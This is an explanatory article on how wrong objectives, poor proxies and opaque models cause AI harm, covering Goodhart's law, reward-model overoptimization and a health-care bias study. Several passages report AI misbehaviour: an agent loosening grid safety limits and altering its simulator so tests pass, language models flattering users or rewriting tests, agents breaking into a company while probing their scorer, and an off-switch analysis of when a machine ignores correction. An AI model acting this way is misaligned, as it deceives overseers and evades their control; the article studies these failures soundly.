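# Model-level risks in AI: wrong objectives, unsuitable proxies and opaque models

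## How objectives, proxies, expert knowledge and opacity create risk

A predictive model is a computer program that developers fit to past records to estimate something about new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient will fall ill. A model can fail because a chip overheats or an attacker feeds it false data, but it can also do harm while working exactly as its developers built it. They may have made it maximise the wrong quantity, trained it on a poor stand-in for the outcome that matters, or left out something that every experienced practitioner knows. If nobody can follow how the model reaches its outputs, such a fault may last for years. These dangers are sometimes called model-level risks, but the term has no single agreed definition, and the main catalogues of AI risk use different categories.

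A hypothetical example makes the faults easier to tell apart. Some of a hospital's patients become dangerously ill at home in the weeks after discharge, and its managers believe that a nurse's phone call on the third day would catch these cases in time. Calling everyone would waste nurses' time and alarm people who are recovering well, so the hospital buys a model that estimates each patient's risk, and nurses call those above a threshold. The purpose is to have fewer people dangerously ill at home without making too many needless calls. Turning that purpose into a decision about whom to call involves several choices, and a mistake in any of them can go undetected in the model's test results.

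### From the purpose to the data

The hospital's database does not record which patients became dangerously ill at home, so the developers use emergency readmission to the same hospital within thirty days, which the billing office already records. Readmission is now the model's *target variable*, or label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Readmission misses patients who die at home or go to another hospital. Where such gaps are systematic, the data have *label bias*, a consistent difference between the recorded target variable and the outcome of interest.

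The usual test cannot detect this problem. Developers run the model on records they set aside and count how often its predictions match the readmission column. That column lists a man who died at home as not having come back, so a low risk estimate for him counts as a success. More data of the same kind will not help, and a more powerful model will only reproduce the error more exactly. Buyers of medical models often also look at the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who came back above a randomly chosen patient who did not, but it depends on the same column and has the same flaw. The hospital needs to assess the score's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures what its users take it to measure, and agreement with the billing data cannot establish that.

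Steimers and Schneider (2022) explain in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* why this choice matters so much. In ordinary software, a team writes code to meet a specification, but in machine learning the data themselves have to contain the specification. Steimers and Schneider therefore list relevance as a separate criterion of data quality, since a dataset may be accurate, complete, consistent and up to date and still be the wrong one for the task. The hospital's billing data could meet every criterion on their list except relevance.

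A proxy that is good enough for prediction may also stop tracking what it stands for once people try to raise it. If the hospital paid its wards by readmissions avoided, a ward could raise its score by turning sick people away. This would be a *proxy failure*, in which raising a proxy eventually makes the thing it stands for worse.

The developers then give the model each patient's age, diagnoses, blood results, temperature at discharge and number of hospital visits in the past year. The visit count is a proxy too, meant to show how ill a patient is, but it also depends on how near the hospital she lives and whether anyone can drive her there.

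The temperature reading raises a different problem, which is missing expert knowledge. Steroid drugs can suppress fever, so a nurse gives little weight to a normal temperature in a patient on a high dose. If the developers left out the drug list, or the records contain too few such patients for training to pick up the pattern, a normal temperature will lower the model's risk estimate even for people with a hidden infection. This error has little effect on measured accuracy. If patients on steroids make up 2% of discharges, the model could be wrong about every one of them and lose at most two percentage points.

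### From the training loss to the decision

The *objective* of a system is the quantity that developers build or train it to maximize. Economists call it a utility function, and developers of systems that learn by trial and error call it a reward function. Developers of predictive models usually use a *loss* instead, which training minimizes.

A common choice is the log loss. If the model gives a patient a risk *p* and she comes back, the penalty is −ln *p*; if she does not, it is −ln(1 − *p*). An estimate of 20% therefore has a penalty of 1.61 when the patient returns and 0.22 when she does not. Among patients of whom one in five returns, that estimate has an average penalty of about 0.50, against 0.69 for an estimate of 50%, and no other estimate does better than 20%. The average log loss is thus lowest when the estimate matches the actual rate, which is a sensible property for scoring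 forecasts. But the formula does not include nurses, phone calls or deaths, so it does not measure how much good the hospital does by acting on the forecasts. That depends on a utility function for decisions, which somebody has to supply.

Suppose a missed case does nine units of harm to the hospital and its patients, and a false alarm does one. Suppose also, for now, that a call to a patient who is falling ill prevents all the harm. For a patient with risk *p*, the expected harm is 9*p* without a call and 1 − *p* with one. Calling is better when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when the risk is above 10%. In general, the threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a missed case.

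Many software packages set the threshold at 50% by default. By the same formula, this seemingly neutral setting is correct only for a hospital that considers a missed case and a needless call equally bad. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% risk. Under the 50% rule, the nurses call nobody, 20 people fall ill, and the loss is 20 × 9 = 180 units. Under the 10% rule, they call everybody, 80 of the calls are needless, and the loss is 80 units. The forecasts are identical under both rules, and only the utility function behind the threshold differs.

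Accuracy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. If a call counts as a prediction of illness, calling nobody is right for 80 patients in 100, and calling everybody is right for 20. The effect is less obvious but more deceptive when most patients are at low risk. Suppose we add 900 patients with a 2% risk to the 100 above. A hospital that never calls anyone is then 96.2% accurate, at an expected cost of 342 units. If it calls the 100 patients at higher risk, accuracy falls to 90.2%, but the expected cost also falls, to 242 units. A manager who compared only the accuracy figures would choose the worse policy. The AUC would not help, because it measures how the model ranks patients and is the same at every threshold.

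The nine-to-one ratio is a judgement about how bad each outcome is, not a result from the data, and reasonable people will differ on it. At four to one, the threshold would be 20%, and the hospital would have no reason to prefer either policy for its 100 patients. The threshold also depends on how much harm a call averts. If a call averts only half the harm, the threshold at nine to one rises to about 18%, and calling everybody costs 170 units, only slightly less than the 180 for calling nobody. The model estimates each patient's risk but not the benefit of calling, which can be small even when the risk is high.

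The earlier faults also affect this step. Suppose that only eight of the twenty patients who fall ill return to this hospital. A model that predicts readmission perfectly will estimate the risk at 8%, which is below the correct threshold. Nobody gets a call, and the cost returns to 180 units, even though the developers trained the model correctly and the managers' arithmetic was right.

### Why nobody notices

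If a nurse knew that a normal temperature had lowered a steroid patient's score, she could ignore the score and pick up the phone. Steimers and Schneider call someone who approves or overrules a system's decisions a critic. They warn that adding a critic does not automatically reduce the risk, partly because the person may not understand the situation well enough. The nurse in this example sees only names and percentages, so she cannot tell why a patient's score is low.

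She might be unable to see more for three different reasons. The simplest is secrecy, where the vendor treats the formula as a trade secret and the contract forbids the hospital to inspect it. The second is a lack of technical skill. The vendor may have published everything, but in a form that takes statistical training to read, so the hospital's statistician can understand the model but the nurse can't. The third is complexity, which is harder to deal with. A neural network may combine its inputs through millions of learned numbers, and a skilled reader with full access can inspect each of them without learning why one patient scored 8%. Steimers and Schneider observe that an engineer can trace a decision back through the code in conventional software, but that this is close to impossible with deep neural networks. Even decision trees, which look readable on paper, can become too complex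 for people to understand in real use.

Each obstacle needs its own remedy, and removing one may only expose the next. A court order can end secrecy by giving a hospital access to the vendor's files, but the network may still be too complex for the hospital's own experts to follow. The term *opaque model* usually covers secrecy, complexity or both, but not a lack of skill, which is the reader's limitation. The opposite is an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough in form that a person can read how it reaches each output.

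*Transparency* and *explainability* sound alike, and people often run them together. Steimers and Schneider insist on keeping them apart. Transparency concerns what the people responsible for a system disclose about it to those with a stake in it: its purpose, for instance, or its target variable, data, tests and limits. Explainability is the capacity to give reasons for a model's outputs that a given audience can understand. The hospital's vendor could be fully transparent about the readmission label while the network remained inexplicable, and for catching label bias that disclosure would be worth more than any account of the network's inner workings. (Having drawn the distinction, the two authors then rank systems on a single four-step scale of "transparency and explainability", from "explainable" down to "black box", which rather blurs it again.)

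When a model is too complex to read, developers can attach a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of its output that a separate method produces after training. One concern is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed. For example, the nurse might read that a patient scored low because he is young, when the score depended mostly on his temperature. That explanation would be clear and plausible but false. Steimers and Schneider note that coherent information about a decision may still be inaccurate or incomplete.

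### How catalogues and experts class these faults

Steimers and Schneider scatter these faults across their list of eight sources of AI risk: fairness, privacy, the degree of automation and control, the complexity of the task and its setting, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and technological maturity. Opacity has its own heading. Biased objective functions and badly formulated problems appear under fairness, as causes of unfair outcomes. Reward hacking, in which a system scores highly on its reward function while defeating its purpose, comes under complexity. Their example is a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people, so it keeps its sensors pointed at whoever it has found and misses events elsewhere. This system and the hospital's 50% threshold both have the wrong objective, but the list would put them under different headings.

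*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest catalogue. It gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into 24 subdomains. One subdomain is "Lack of transparency or interpretability", and reward hacking falls under another, which covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. No subdomain is named for unsuitable proxies, so the hospital's readmission label would probably fall under unequal performance across groups or lack of capability, depending on whom it harmed. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts risks by whether they originate in a model's inputs, its inference, its outputs or outside the technology.

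The vocabulary is as unsettled as the headings. Slattery and colleagues complain that the field uses one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. For example, "faithfulness" can mean that an explanation matches a model's computation, but Bagehorn and colleagues record "lack of faithfulness" as another name for hallucination, the unrelated problem of a generative model producing false content.

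Experts surveyed in 2025 did not rate lack of transparency among the five most severe AI risks, a group that included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, a Delphi study of the MIT group's 24 subdomains of risk. Over three rounds between September and November, 272 experts answered anonymously, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. More of them claimed expertise in lack of transparency (163) than in any other risk. On average, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, for example more than a million deaths, assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. These estimates are personal beliefs. Each expert rated only the risks he or she claimed to know, and Saeri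 and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than most.

The experts' written comments are more instructive than the ratings. One expert denied that missing transparency has serious consequences for society "in itself" and attributed the harm to the risks that follow from it. Another, writing about health care, thought opaque diagnostic systems were a severe danger to patients because doctors cannot validate or contest a decision they do not understand. A further comment was that models are often correct for the wrong reasons and then fail on unfamiliar cases. The hospital example suggests that both views of opacity are partly right. The problems came from the choice of readmission label, the omission of the steroids and the threshold, but opacity removed one of the ways somebody might have noticed them.

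### The competing remedies

Critics of fixed objectives argue that developers should stop building systems that maximize one fixed quantity. Researchers who approach the problem through measurement want developers to treat every proxy as a measuring instrument and show that it is valid. Others would build expert knowledge into the model. Advocates of interpretable models want people to be able to read how a model reaches its outputs, while others keep the opaque model and try to explain it. Some doubt that explanations are worth much and would rely on tested performance. Lawmakers have turned to legal duties of transparency and explanation. Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions: whether explanations help people catch a model's errors, and which checks reveal a wrong objective or proxy.

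## The case against maximising a fixed objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that any system built to maximize a simplified objective can fail like the hospital ward that turns sick people away to avoid readmissions. He compares the problem to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" (quoted in Neth, 2026, *Against Proxy Optimization*). If the objective depends on only some of the variables the system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of them. Russell argues that the danger grows with the system's competence.

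Economists know the idea as *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure." In AI systems that maximize a reward function, the problem is called reward hacking. The hospital's readmission label was faulty before anyone tried to raise or lower it, but the failures that worry Russell appear, or get worse, when a system optimizes a measure.

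Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much harm comes from optimising a flawed measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Russell's warning concerns the strong form, which gives developers a reason to stop building systems that maximise fixed objectives because the extra optimisation does harm rather than only wasting effort.

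### What happens to the features a proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) turned the argument into a theorem. They describe the world by a list of numbers called features, such as one person's well-being or the amount of beauty in a city. *True utility* depends on all of them. The proxy depends on fewer, perhaps because nobody can measure the rest. Increasing any feature raises true utility but uses resources, which are too limited to maximise every feature at once. Each feature also has a lower bound. The system changes the world within these limits until the proxy is as high as possible.

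The theorem shows that by then every feature the proxy omits has fallen to its lower bound. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted feature were still above its lower bound when the proxy was at its maximum, the system could lower that feature slightly without changing the proxy, and use the freed part of the budget to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy above its maximum, which is impossible.

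The proof depends on the omitted feature competing with the others for one budget and on the system being able to control it, not on how much people value it. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. It will spend less time making papers original or significant so that it can produce more of them. It has no such reason to neglect the view from its windows, since a worse view would not free any time.

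Neth also works through a case with two features. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, and let true utility be *x* + *y*. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget requires that 2^*x* + 2^*y* be at most 20, so each further unit of either feature uses twice as much of the budget as the last. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. A system that maximizes *x* ends with *y* = 0 and *x* ≈ 4.25, which gives a true utility of about 4.25.

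If the world starts at (3, 3), utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25. Neth's model leaves the route open, but suppose the system first spends whatever is left of the budget and only then cuts into beauty:

| Happiness *x* (the proxy) | Beauty *y* | True utility *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Utility rises at first because the starting point uses only 16 of the 20 units, so happiness can increase without any loss of beauty. The problem begins when the budget runs out and more happiness requires giving up beauty. At (4, 2), a small gain in happiness means losing four times as much beauty, and near the end it means losing about nineteen times as much. The system keeps making the exchange because the loss of beauty does not lower the proxy.

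Starting from (2, 2), the system ends in the same corner, but utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. Maximizing the proxy was better than doing nothing, though utility was still far below 6.64. The theorem alone is therefore not enough reason to reject proxies.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be severe under a condition they call *Compactness*. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that meet the cost limit and have at least that utility is closed and bounded, even when the lower bounds on features are ignored. A state therefore cannot keep changing in one direction without eventually exceeding the cost limit or falling below that utility level. Under this condition, a system that maximizes the proxy will push true utility down to any given level, provided that the lower bound of some omitted feature is low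 enough.

Neth objects to the proviso. The happiness example meets Compactness, but the world that starts at (2, 2) improves because beauty cannot go below zero. If the lower bound were −10, the system would push beauty down to −10, happiness would reach about 4.32, and utility would end at −5.68. Compactness therefore does not establish that harm occurs in a given case.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that has a worst possible value. Whether a proxy does harm should hardly depend on whether true utility can fall without limit. For example, if we pass *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, the ranking of states stays the same and the system ends in the same bad corner, but Compactness fails.

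Neth's two replacement conditions directly concern what the omitted features contribute. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true utility keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. A system that maximizes the proxy then always misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. The happiness example meets Minimal Balance from either starting point. It meets Actual Balance from (3, 3), since today's utility of 6 is more than 4.25, the highest possible with the omitted feature at its minimum, but not from (2, 2).

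Neth distinguishes the loss relative to the best outcome from the loss relative to the status quo. In the example, the best attainable utility is about 2.4 higher than the utility at the proxy's maximum, so it would be worth giving up to 2.4 in utility to discover the true utility function and maximize that. Relative to the status quo, maximizing the proxy loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

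Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove. If a world with no beauty is worse than ours however happy its people are, a system that removes all beauty obviously does harm. The theorem adds that the system will remove it. Neth's argument therefore needs a separate judgement for each application, though often an easy one. A school that taught only test technique would be worse than most existing schools, whatever its scores. A more serious limit, which Neth concedes, is that both conditions concern the end of the process. The model doesn't cover how fast a system gets there, so a proxy could do good for a long time first.

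### Reward models and the limits of staying close

Chatbot developers rarely write the whole objective by hand. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and it is least reliable for answers unlike the ones people compared. Developers therefore limit how far the chatbot may drift from the model they started with. They usually measure drift by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln(*P*/*Q*) over the trained chatbot's answers, where *P* is the chatbot's probability of giving an answer and *Q* is the original model's. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every answer.

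Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that made overoptimization a standard concern. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, fitted proxy reward models to its choices, and then trained against the proxies. As the trained model drifted from its starting point, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. Later researchers found a similar rise and fall in methods that don't use a separate reward model.

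Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* answers, and choosing the best of many random answers has sharply diminishing returns. Let σ be the spread of true reward among answers, *K* the permitted KL divergence and *p* the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The average gain then cannot exceed

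σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

If every answer were relevant to every prompt, the maximum gain would be 4.2σ with 3,000 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so a hundred times the data would raise the ceiling by only 1σ. The formula also gives developers a rough limit on drift. Once *K* passes about ln(*pM*), more drift cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. Their curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. But the judgments again came from a model instead of people, so the experiment shows how well a chatbot's answers can score with another model, whose judgments may be more consistent than human ones.

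Limiting drift works only if a small drift keeps the errors small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a small drift can still allow large errors. They treat proxy reward as true utility plus an error and ask how often the error is enormous. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of personal wealth, extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare.

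Suppose the chance that an error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*², and a chatbot behaves like the original 99% of the time but otherwise gives answers with errors above 1,000. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08. If the errors are a thousand times larger and the bad answers a thousand times rarer, the gain is as large as before and the divergence drops to about 0.00015. Proxy reward can therefore rise sharply while the chatbot stays arbitrarily close to the original and becomes no more useful.

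With a *light-tailed* error, the chance of an extreme value falls off at least exponentially. If the chance of exceeding *t* is e^(−*t*), the same trick requires a divergence of about 10, however rare the bad answers are. Kwa and colleagues prove that when true utility is also light-tailed, has no upper limit and is independent of the error, loosening the penalty on drift lets true utility grow without limit. Under these conditions, heavy optimization of an imperfect proxy can still raise true utility.

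To see which case real reward models resemble, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot with an open reward model called Starling. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which means they were light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with extremely high scores and found none that scored high enough to offset the drift they required. This is mildly reassuring, but they looked at only two fairly small reward models, and they note that the independence assumption seems false in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether Goodhart's law takes its weak or its strong form.

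Language models usually fail in less exotic ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), covers padded answers, flattery, invented reasoning and, in systems that write and run code, rewritten tests. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to compression. A reward model reduces many qualities to a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. Automatic checks do not remove the problem, because a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem will reward a lucky guess as highly as a sound derivation. As in the theorem, the reward omits a feature that matters. Wang and colleagues call their account a hypothesis, however, and it is more useful for organizing known failures than for predicting new ones.

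### Why a weaker system can do better

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable agent to make a fixed objective safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions that lead to them. Such objectives are attractive because a developer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

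Marklund and colleagues imagine a robot with random settings, which falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. A supremely capable robot with a random objective would instead rearrange the whole world to suit that objective. They call an agent's performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two cases. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, neither of which an incompetent agent could do.

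Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe objective must contain about the designer's wishes. The minimum is the product of two factors. The first generally grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is one divided by the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome. It grows as that chance falls, because a designer who cannot foresee which outcomes will be within reach needs a longer list of alternatives.

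The size of this minimum depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the safety threshold is 0.5, a capable agent with a random objective reliably scores about 0.01, and the chance of attaining any given outcome is at most one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach an impractically large figure by supposing that a single outcome may take terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, except within known clusters in a second version of the theorem. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to them.

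The same paper contains a theorem in favour of proxies, which Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' Law*. For any amount of information about the designer's wishes, however small, there is a proxy with no more information than that which is still useful. An agent that pursues it with some limited amount of optimization pressure does better than the best agent that knows nothing about those wishes. The only substantive condition is that policies that look equally good to an ignorant agent sometimes differ in their actual results. Even a poor proxy can then help the agent choose a better policy, provided that the agent stays close to those policies.

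This is an existence result. It does not cover every poor proxy, and a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular proxy is suitable or how much pressure is safe. Neth's example fits the result. From (2, 2), a system that spent the unused budget and then stopped would reach (4, 2), with a utility of 6, compared with 4.25 for the full maximiser and 4 for a system that does nothing.

Both theorems about harm assume an agent that maximizes its objective, which trained models do not quite do. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that training works with limited data, models and computing time, so the trained model almost never satisfies the stated objective exactly. They count this as another gap between what developers intend and what they get, but it might equally keep a system away from the extremes the theorems describe. Marklund and colleagues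 leave open whether a model that no longer learns after release behaves enough like a maximizer for their results to matter.

### Failures in deployed systems

Social media companies rank posts partly by *engagement*, meaning the clicks, replies and shares that a model expects each post to attract. Engagement is a proxy for what users value, but it omits how they feel afterwards. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this proxy on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They showed users posts from their own engagement-ranked feed and from a chronological feed, and asked about each post. The engagement-ranked feed contained more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, and said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

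That is good evidence that the proxy and users' stated preferences diverge, but not that removing the ranking would make things better. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil content, and the researchers detected no significant change in their polarization. Also, a company that earns its money from advertising may want engagement for its own sake, in which case the ranking serves the company's objective at its users' expense.

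OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is a clearer case because the company publicly called the behaviour a mistake. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

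Before release, standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The company changed several things at once and published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings, so its diagnosis is a best guess. It is clear, though, that the quality OpenAI cared about had declined while the numbers it consulted were favourable.

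AI systems that act on their own can pursue a score in more alarming ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Stopping early and changing the proxy

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising a proxy before doing so makes things worse. Neth calls a version of this "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best available proxy, monitoring how things are going overall, and stopping when they start to get worse. In the happiness example, a system that starts from (3, 3) and stops at the right moment reaches 6.58, almost the best possible 6.64. The method only requires someone to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not to specify or measure it.

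That can still be hard. Harm may come years after its cause, or an unrelated event may hide it. OpenAI could stop within days because flattery is easy to spot in a conversation, but a slow decline in users' judgement would have been much harder to see. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Aouad and colleagues offer a partial answer for RLHF with a formula that ties the drift limit to the amount of feedback, but it relies on an idealized model of how answers vary in quality. Developers still have to check something other than the reward, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Stopping early also assumes that an autonomous system will let people stop it.

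A second approach is to replace the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as how much true utility a small increase in it adds per unit of budget. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a unit of budget adds four times as much utility through beauty as through happiness, so the system should shift spending towards beauty. For cases with many features, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a proxy that tracks the most and least sensitive ones at each moment and holds the rest constant. They prove that, under Compactness, the system then converges on the best state the budget allows.

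Neth replies that people lack the measurements this solution requires. Finding the sensitivities means measuring true utility, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Holding the other features constant also requires measuring them. This criticism undermines the guarantee but not the general advice to revise proxies.

Revision is easier if developers keep people's priorities out of the training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares two ways for an organization to treat some errors as worse than others. The hospital that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless call could give missed cases nine times the weight in training. A patient with a true risk of 10% would then get a score of 50%, and nurses could use the default threshold of 50%. Alternatively, the developers could train the model to estimate risks accurately,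 and the hospital could set the threshold at 10%.

In theory, the two methods lead to the same decisions. In practice, developers also add terms to the loss that discourage extreme scores, and weighted training can then give the same score to patients whom the hospital needs to tell apart. Changing the threshold later cannot separate them. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, separating the prediction from the priorities is at least as good as weighted training for every decision the hospital might face, including ones it has not thought of. He warns that some common weightings may not meet these conditions. Weighted training can also be better if staff find it hard to turn probabilities into good decisions. Separating the two protects only against a change in priorities, not against a badly chosen target variable.

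### Several proxies and an uncertain objective

Developers can also use several proxies at once. In RLHF, they may train a group of reward models and trust a high score only when the models agree. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model is less likely to earn a high reward, and Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced overoptimization. But reward models that learn from the same comparisons are likely to miss the same things. Neth makes the same point about sets of proxies in general. If none of them includes beauty, their sum is another proxy that omits it, and the theorem still applies. Adding measures helps to the extent that they capture something the others missed.

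Russell's own, more radical proposal in *Human Compatible* (2019) is to give a machine the goal of satisfying human preferences but leave it uncertain about what they are, so that it has to learn them from people's behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which Russell co-wrote, shows why such a machine might accept correction. Suppose it believes an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it proposes the action and lets the user switch it off, the user will allow the action only if it is worth 10, so the expected value is 6. A machine that was certain of its objective would see no benefit in asking.

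The result depends on the user's judgement. If the user chooses wrongly 40% of the time, the value of asking falls to 2, the same as acting without permission, and above that error rate the machine does better to ignore the user. The result also depends on what the machine is uncertain about. If it considers many possible weights for happiness but never the possibility that beauty matters, further learning will only make it more confident in an objective that omits beauty. Neth therefore doubts that learning preferences is any easier than constructing a good proxy. It is also not enough for the machine to be rational in the economist's sense of having consistent preferences, because a perfectly consistent machine may still pursue a terrible objective.

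Marklund and colleagues are more hopeful about learning that continues after release. A designer who writes an objective once has to foresee every situation, but one who can respond to what the agent does needs to judge only the situations that arise. The agent can also ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They have not proved that this avoids catastrophe and leave the question to future work. In the meantime, somebody has to check the objective separately from the agent's performance. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) makes this a separate step in validation, because an agent can be optimal for its stated objective and still be wrong for the organization using it. That check is possible when the objective is written down, but harder when a model has acquired one that its developers do not know about.

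## The case for treating proxies as measurements to be validated

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan look for the most serious error earlier, when developers choose the target variable. A wrong label can do harm even if a model predicts it perfectly and nobody tries to raise or lower its value, so Goodhart's law does not cover this case.

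Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought vocabulary from the quantitative social sciences to this argument. Health need, teaching quality and danger to the public are *constructs*, which people reason about but cannot observe directly, so data used to represent them needs validation. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns this idea into questions for an organization to answer while deciding whether to build a predictive tool.

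### The care-management study

The standard example comes from American health care. Many health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to identify the patients likely to need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

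Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial model's outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had its inputs, its target variable and the patients' later medical records, so they could find out whether and why it went wrong. Their sample contained 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year, the software scored every patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

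The score did not mean the same thing for everyone, because Black patients were more ill than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher cholesterol and more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The cause was the label the manufacturer had trained the model to predict, which was the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. The manufacturer had reasonably assumed that sicker people cost more. The model predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found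 almost no racial bias.

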